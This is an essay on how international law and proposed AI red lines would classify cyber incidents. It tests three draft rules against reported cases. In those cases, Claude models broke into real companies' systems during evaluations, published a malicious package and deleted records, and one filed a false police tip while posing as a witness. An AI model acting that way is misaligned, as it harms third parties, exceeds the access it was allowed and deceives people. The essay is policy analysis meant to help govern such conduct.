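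This dispute matters more because governments say so little about real incidents. If only conduct counts as state practice, there is very little practice on which to base customary law on cyber force. If papers count too, the 37 states that have written them have much more influence on the law than other states.

Governments have been more willing to discuss hypothetical cyber operations than real ones. Estonia's foreign ministry organised four workshops in 2022 and 2023 where officials worked through scenarios, with sessions on the use of force and self-defence. Nobody could attribute remarks to individual speakers, so lawyers could test arguments without committing their governments to them.

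One scenario question was whether a state violates another's sovereignty by installing malware that it never activates. Some participants thought that any malicious access was a violation, while others thought a violation required an effect on the victim's territory. Someone also asked whether malware that security staff remove before it can stop a system would count as an attempt or a threat. The discussion did not settle these points, but it showed officials where they disagreed without any of them having to accuse another state.

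The experts behind the Tallinn Manual are also working on a third edition. CCDCOE invited specialists from around the world to suggest changes based on what states had done since 2017. The plan presented at the first Estonian workshop was to consult governments in 2024 and 2025, finish the manuscript in 2026 and publish in 2027. The new edition may also cover investment, trade and environmental law. Just Security's biography of Marko Milanovic, one of the general editors, describes the project as ongoing, and the edition had not appeared by early December 2026.

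Like its predecessors, the new manual will be an academic work, but it could have more influence because it can draw on dozens of published government positions, while the first manual had almost none. The danger is that governments will quote the manual and then be quoted in it, so that two sources appear to agree independently when one has copied the other.

### Cases before principles for AI

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has begun to compare the two fields. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026) examines what talks on military AI could learn from the norms for cyberspace, including how those norms treat accountability and confidence-building. The rest of the comparison here is inference.

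Negotiators could begin with cases, as the Estonian workshops did. They would first agree on some clearly acceptable and some clearly forbidden uses of AI, then try to narrow the area between them. For instance, they might accept an agent that looks for weaknesses in its owner's network with permission, and forbid one that shuts down foreign hospitals without a human decision. They could then discuss an agent that has permission to test its owner's network but follows a connection into a supplier's server.

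Each answer would help with the next case. If negotiators decide that the agent at the supplier crosses the line, they can ask whether it still would if it stopped at the login page, or if the supplier's contract allowed security tests. Governments that could never agree on a definition of "unauthorised intrusion" might agree on most of these examples. The method would also expose false agreement, because two states would notice if they classified the same outage in opposite ways.

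The cyber record also shows the limits of this method. The Tallinn experts agreed on how to classify the extreme cases in 2013, but the payment-system shutdown is still unclassified. Governments may deliberately leave some cases open because they want to use those techniques themselves. A fixed list of cases would also go out of date quickly as AI systems change, so negotiators would have to keep adding to it.

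An AI agreement could address this silence by requiring each party to state, within 90 days of a serious incident on its territory, whether it thinks anyone crossed a red line, and why. A government could still give an evasive answer, but other parties could compare it with earlier ones. Governments would find this duty easier to accept than a similar one for armed attacks, provided that a finding could lead only to an inspection or a suspension. A standing panel of experts could also publish its own view, so that an incident would have some classification even if the government said nothing.

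The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have not yet put an agreed limit in writing. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Without a text or worked examples, each government can decide for itself whether an officer who approves a hundred targets in an hour is "involved".

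## The same AI incidents judged by harm, by conduct and by technical features

Cases can also test the wording of a rule before any government signs it. Suppose negotiators want a red line on AI cyberattacks and have three invented drafts to choose from:

- The *harm draft*: an AI system must not carry out a cyber operation whose scale and effects are comparable to those of a kinetic attack that would count as a use of force.
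- The *entry draft*: an AI system must not enter a real computer system without permission from whoever controls it.
- The *technical draft*: nobody may train an AI model with more than 10^24 computing operations, or build one that takes over an agreed test network in more than half of its attempts.

The harm draft adapts Rule 69 of the Tallinn Manual but also applies when no state is involved. The entry draft is a conduct rule. The technical draft contains two limits, and exceeding either is a breach. The compute limit comes from the draft treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The pass mark of one half is arbitrary.

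### Four cases

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a piece of secret information from another machine. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used what it obtained there to get further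 into the company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into another company but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

In September, Anthropic added that Opus 4.7 had also deleted records. It also disclosed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It found no attempt by any of the models to conceal their actions.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police was a much smaller matter. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists it among several kinds of behaviour that had "minimal real-world impact". On 18 July, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it used the tip form to say that it remembered seeing someone who matched the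 description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the police said the tip had gone to spam and never reached investigators.

In the third case, nobody outside a laboratory was affected. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does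 not show what a member of the public could do with them. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

The last case is invented. A gang orders an AI agent to shut down a regional power grid in January. The agent breaks into the control network with no further human help and cuts power to two million people for three days, without damaging any equipment.

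| Case | Harm draft | Entry draft | Technical draft: compute | Technical draft: test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude break-ins | No breach: too little damage | Breach | Almost certainly a breach | Unknown: AISI has published no result for these models |
| False tip | No breach | No breach: the form was open to the public | Probably a breach | Unknown, but probably no breach |
| AISI's simulated network | No breach | No breach: the network was not real, and AISI gave permission | Almost certainly a breach | Breach |
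| Three-day power cut | Breach if people die, disputed if nobody does | Breach | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

The compute entries are estimates because AI companies often keep their training figures secret. But Scher and colleagues estimate that two open models from 2025 exceeded the limit, with DeepSeek-R1 using four times as much compute as it allows and gpt-oss-120B five times. Leading models in 2026 have almost certainly used more.

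### What the harm draft misses

The harm draft almost never counts a harmless event as a violation, which is its one great advantage. It excludes the laboratory test and the tip that went to spam. Its only likely false positive is an accident treated as an attack, for instance if a power company hired an AI agent to look for weaknesses and the agent caused a deadly blackout by mistake.

None of the four incidents would cross the line, because deleting one company's records is nowhere near comparable to a bombing. The break-ins are a serious omission, since the damage stayed small partly through luck. PyPI's security systems removed the package after an hour, and Mythos 5 had not chosen which computers would install it. If a hospital's computers had been among the 15 that did, the same conduct could have done much more harm.

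Judging the power cut by its harm could give different answers depending on the weather, even if the agent did exactly the same thing. Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), a study from a German think tank, makes the same point by comparing two cities: people in Rome could probably cope with a short power cut in mild autumn weather, but the same cut could be deadly in Kyiv when it is below freezing. If the gang attacked in May, perhaps nobody would die, and governments would then disagree about whether three days without electricity is comparable to a kinetic attack.

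### What the entry draft catches and misses

The entry draft covers all four Claude incidents and the power cut. An inspector can establish a breach from a log showing that an agent entered a system without permission, and doesn't have to wait for damage or estimate it.

However, somebody has to look at the log. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by late July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic found them by reviewing about 141,000 test runs, but missed the January incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts. A later scan covered 481 million transcripts. An international inspector could not do this without access to the company's records, so the rule would have to require the company to keep and share them.

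The wording also has to address what an AI system "knew". Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic largely accepted this explanation and called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards finishing the task. Its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Studies of the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence about what it had really concluded.

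If the entry draft banned only *knowing* intrusion, an inspector would have to determine whether the model knew it was intruding, which Anthropic's own researchers could not do with full access to the model. Holding the operator responsible whatever the model believed would make the draft much easier to apply and avoid most of the disputes about intention that arise in the law on force. Anthropic could then offer the false instructions and the faulty connection as reasons for leniency, but it would still have crossed the red line.

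A rule this strict covers trivial events. An agent that opens a neighbour's unprotected printer while looking for its owner's has entered a real system without permission. The rule would also cause arguments about some of the behaviour that Anthropic disclosed in October. In one group of cases, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on somebody else's server, which is plainly an unauthorised entry. In another, it worked around a restriction on a public website to reach data that required a token or a fee. Lawyers would have to decide whether the public site and the restricted data count as one system or two. Governments would also want an exemption for their spies, as with the ban on breaking into systems discussed earlier.

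The draft also misses some harmful events. An agent could flood a hospital's website with traffic until it stopped working, without entering the hospital's network. An agent with permission to run a power grid could black out a city. An AI system could teach a human how to break in. The false tip also falls outside the draft, but a different conduct rule would cover it. Claude presented itself as a witness who had seen someone near the scene, and the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* includes posing as a human among its examples.

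### Conduct rules in the cyber record

The UN's voluntary norm on critical infrastructure, agreed in 2015, would cover the flooded hospital. Under it, states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or "otherwise impairs" its use in serving the public. A short interruption is enough, so nobody has to show that it was as bad as a bombing. The norm requires some effect, which makes it a less pure conduct rule than the entry draft, but it sets no minimum level of harm.

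Interface considers the norm sound in theory but vague in practice, because states have no common definition of critical infrastructure and some keep their lists secret. German law designates only some hospitals as critical infrastructure for cybersecurity purposes, so a state that disabled a smaller hospital might comply with the norm even if patients died. An AI red line could avoid this problem by listing the types of facility it covers, such as all hospitals with inpatients.

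Another weakness of the norm is that it covers only activity "contrary to" a state's "obligations under international law", so a government that denies breaking the law can also deny breaching the norm. This brings back some of the disputes that a simple rule about targets could have avoided.

Interface proposes more specific guidance in the form of seven "red flags". Each is a sign that a peacetime cyber operation backed by a state has become irresponsible and deserves a firm response:

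- causing physical harm, injury or death;
- inflicting widespread psychological harm;
- intervening in another country's political processes;
- triggering physical disruption or destruction;
- preparing to disrupt civilian infrastructure later;
- preparing a military battleground;
- lacking or losing control of an operation.

The flags about injury and destruction depend on effects. The flag about civilian infrastructure applies to hidden malware before anything has stopped working, so it covers Volt Typhoon, while the ban on force, as usually read, does not. The flag about control applies to operators who release self-spreading malware without a reliable way to stop it, or who use AI-written code without reviewing it. The Claude break-ins resemble these cases because neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew what the models could reach, but Interface was writing about states.

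The study drew on 34 interviews and a survey of 29 people. The working group behind it concentrated on Chinese campaigns, which may make Beijing suspicious of the study. But its examples also include Stuxnet and disruptive malware planted in Russia's power grid.

In *When Do Cyber Campaigns Cross a Line?*, written for Lawfare, Uren (2025) doubts that the people who plan cyber operations care about norms. He argues that the think tank Interface's list will not change what states do, though states do care about political consequences and retaliation. States have observed the line against killing people, and Interface found no operation that had publicly and directly crossed it. They have interfered in elections fairly often, and stronger states have damaged weaker states' equipment when they thought they could get away with it. The United States objects to Volt Typhoon, but Uren thinks its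 concerns are overshadowed by its disputes with China over tariffs, minerals and AI technology.

He is more hopeful about loss of control. No disaster like NotPetya has happened since 2017, and governments do not want an overexcited contractor to start a crisis.

In Uren's account, states have respected the clearest line based on harm and crossed several based on conduct. This could support the harm draft, but killing people is also the act most likely to bring retaliation, whereas states have rarely suffered much for interfering in elections. The wording of a rule probably matters less than the response to a breach. A conduct rule for AI would need penalties that governments were willing to impose on a trading partner.

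### Limits that inspectors can check in advance

Only the technical draft applies before an AI system has done anything in the real world. That matters for AISI's result, which came from a simulation, but *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told organisations that progress in AI had already changed the risks they face. Under the other two drafts, governments would have no grounds to act until somebody used such a model in an attack.

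Inspectors could enforce a limit on compute by tracking chips. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. SB 53's threshold for a frontier model is a hundred times the treaty's limit. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, outside monitored facilities. If each chip performed 500 trillion useful operations per second, 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10^24.

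Governments can also test models they did not build. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with other models on a benchmark of how well a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack.

But the compute limit is a poor way to identify which models have behaved badly. It probably covers the model that sent a false tip to the police as well as the two that took over AISI's network. It also becomes too lenient over time. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that needs 8 × 10^24 operations today would need only 10^24 after three years, and the treaty would permit a model as capable as one it originally banned.

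Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their treaty would let the parties change the limits and would restrict research into more efficient algorithms. The research restriction would be much harder to verify than the chip rules, because a new algorithm can be written down in a notebook. Cyber abilities also change so quickly that the parties would have little time to adjust. In August 2026 The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that open-weight models, which anyone can download, had matched the cyber performance of the best models from four months earlier at a fraction of the cost.

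A fixed test score has the opposite problem, because more models reach it as they improve. By spring 2026, GPT-5.5 was succeeding on 71.4% of AISI's expert cyber tasks and 99% of its practitioner tasks, according to The Decoder. A 90% limit on the practitioner tasks might have identified an exceptional model a year or two earlier, but it would soon apply to ordinary ones.

Forecasts do not help much in choosing a score. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that AI systems can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every eight months, but by February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. That raises the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to almost sixfold. New models then outpaced the February estimate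 too. Treaties usually take years to negotiate, so negotiators would be choosing a score for models that did not yet exist.

A pass mark can also give false reassurance. A model that takes over the test network in one attempt out of ten is well below the limit of one half. But if a gang uses it once against each of 50 similar networks, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success, the probability of taking over at least one is 99.5%. The agent that caused the power cut could therefore have passed the test. Drafters could lower the limit or count success over many attempts, but they would also have to specify the computing power and time allowed for each attempt.

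Testing is also risky, since all four Claude break-ins happened during the kind of test that such a limit would require. Anthropic had run the models without their usual safeguards to measure what they could do. A treaty that relied on cyber tests would need strict rules for isolating the tests.

### Precise lines and the risks they stand for

These difficulties are part of a wider problem with red lines. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere. The interviews covered red lines on AI systems that do AI research, but the objections also apply to red lines on cyberattacks. Participants described a "specification problem", which one of them explained by saying, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the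 risk.

The harm draft and the compute limit are close to the two extremes. The harm draft's wording, "comparable to a kinetic attack", describes what people fear, so applying it to the power cut would always involve an argument. An inspector can check the compute limit of 10^24 operations, but it doesn't describe anything people fear. The entry draft is a reasonable compromise because intrusion is fairly easy to define and comes before most serious cyber harm.

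The researchers were divided on red lines. One worried that early limits would block useful work and late ones would be useless when needed. Another called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Almost all the researchers favoured transparency, such as a duty to report progress in automating AI research, and five clearly preferred it to rigid thresholds. The sample was small and not random (182 people received invitations), so the split is weak evidence about researchers in general. But the participants' preference for reporting suggests that technical thresholds could be used to trigger a review, because a crude limit does much less damage if crossing it only leads to closer scrutiny.

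### Combining the three

If crossing any one of the three draft red lines were a breach, the compute limit would make almost every leading model illegal, and the other two lines would hardly matter. If a breach required crossing all three, the Claude break-ins would be lawful because they did too little damage. SB 53 avoids the first problem by using compute only to decide which developers have duties, but its definition of catastrophe still requires both a listed act and a large amount of harm.

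A better design would use a technical threshold to trigger an inspection, a conduct rule to define a breach, and the scale of the harm to determine the response. The conduct rule could be the draft rule on entry, extended to cover attacks that disable a system from outside.

| Case | Inspection beforehand | Breach | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude break-ins | Yes | Yes | Mandatory report, outside investigation and limits on further testing |
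| False tip | Probably | No | None under this rule |
| AISI's simulated network | Yes | No | Checks on safeguards and security |
| Three-day power cut | Depends on the model | Yes | Suspension of the model, prosecution of the gang and, if a state was behind it, sanctions |

A treaty would require a response to the break-ins close to what Anthropic did voluntarily. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on the day it found suspicious transcripts, and later agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate for at least eight weeks with access to transcripts and staff. A company that preferred to keep such an incident quiet would have to do the same.

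The *technical trigger* has little support in the cyber record, because the rules on force apply whatever tool is used. But that principle concerns what counts as unlawful force, and it does not rule out using a technical feature to choose what to inspect. Support for the trigger comes from AI, where regulators already use compute thresholds and government testers can measure some dangerous abilities in advance. The parties would have to review the trigger often, perhaps every six months. A mistake would usually lead to an unnecessary inspection or miss a model that should have been inspected, and the conduct rule would still apply to the missed model.

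States have found rules like the *conduct rule* easier to agree on than to follow. Governments agreed on the UN's cyber norms, but only as voluntary commitments, and Uren's examples show how readily states break such norms when they expect no serious consequences.

The strongest support is for using harm to decide how to respond. The law on force already uses harm this way by reserving armed self-defence for armed attacks. Interface similarly recommends choosing a response based on which flags an operation has raised and how much harm it has done.

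A response based only on actual harm would still be too lenient towards near misses, which critics also say of effects-based thresholds generally. Tests like those Anthropic ran afterwards could partly fix this. In a simulated exercise resembling the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. An authority could keep a model out of cyber tests until its rate fell below an agreed level, even if its first break-in had done little damage. Anthropic warns that simulated results may not carry over to the real world, so the rate should affect only how long a suspension lasts, not whether the authority finds a breach.

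If the power cut killed nobody, Norway and Thailand might still disagree about how serious it was. But under the combined design both would accept that the gang's agent had crossed the red line, and they would only have to negotiate the penalty.
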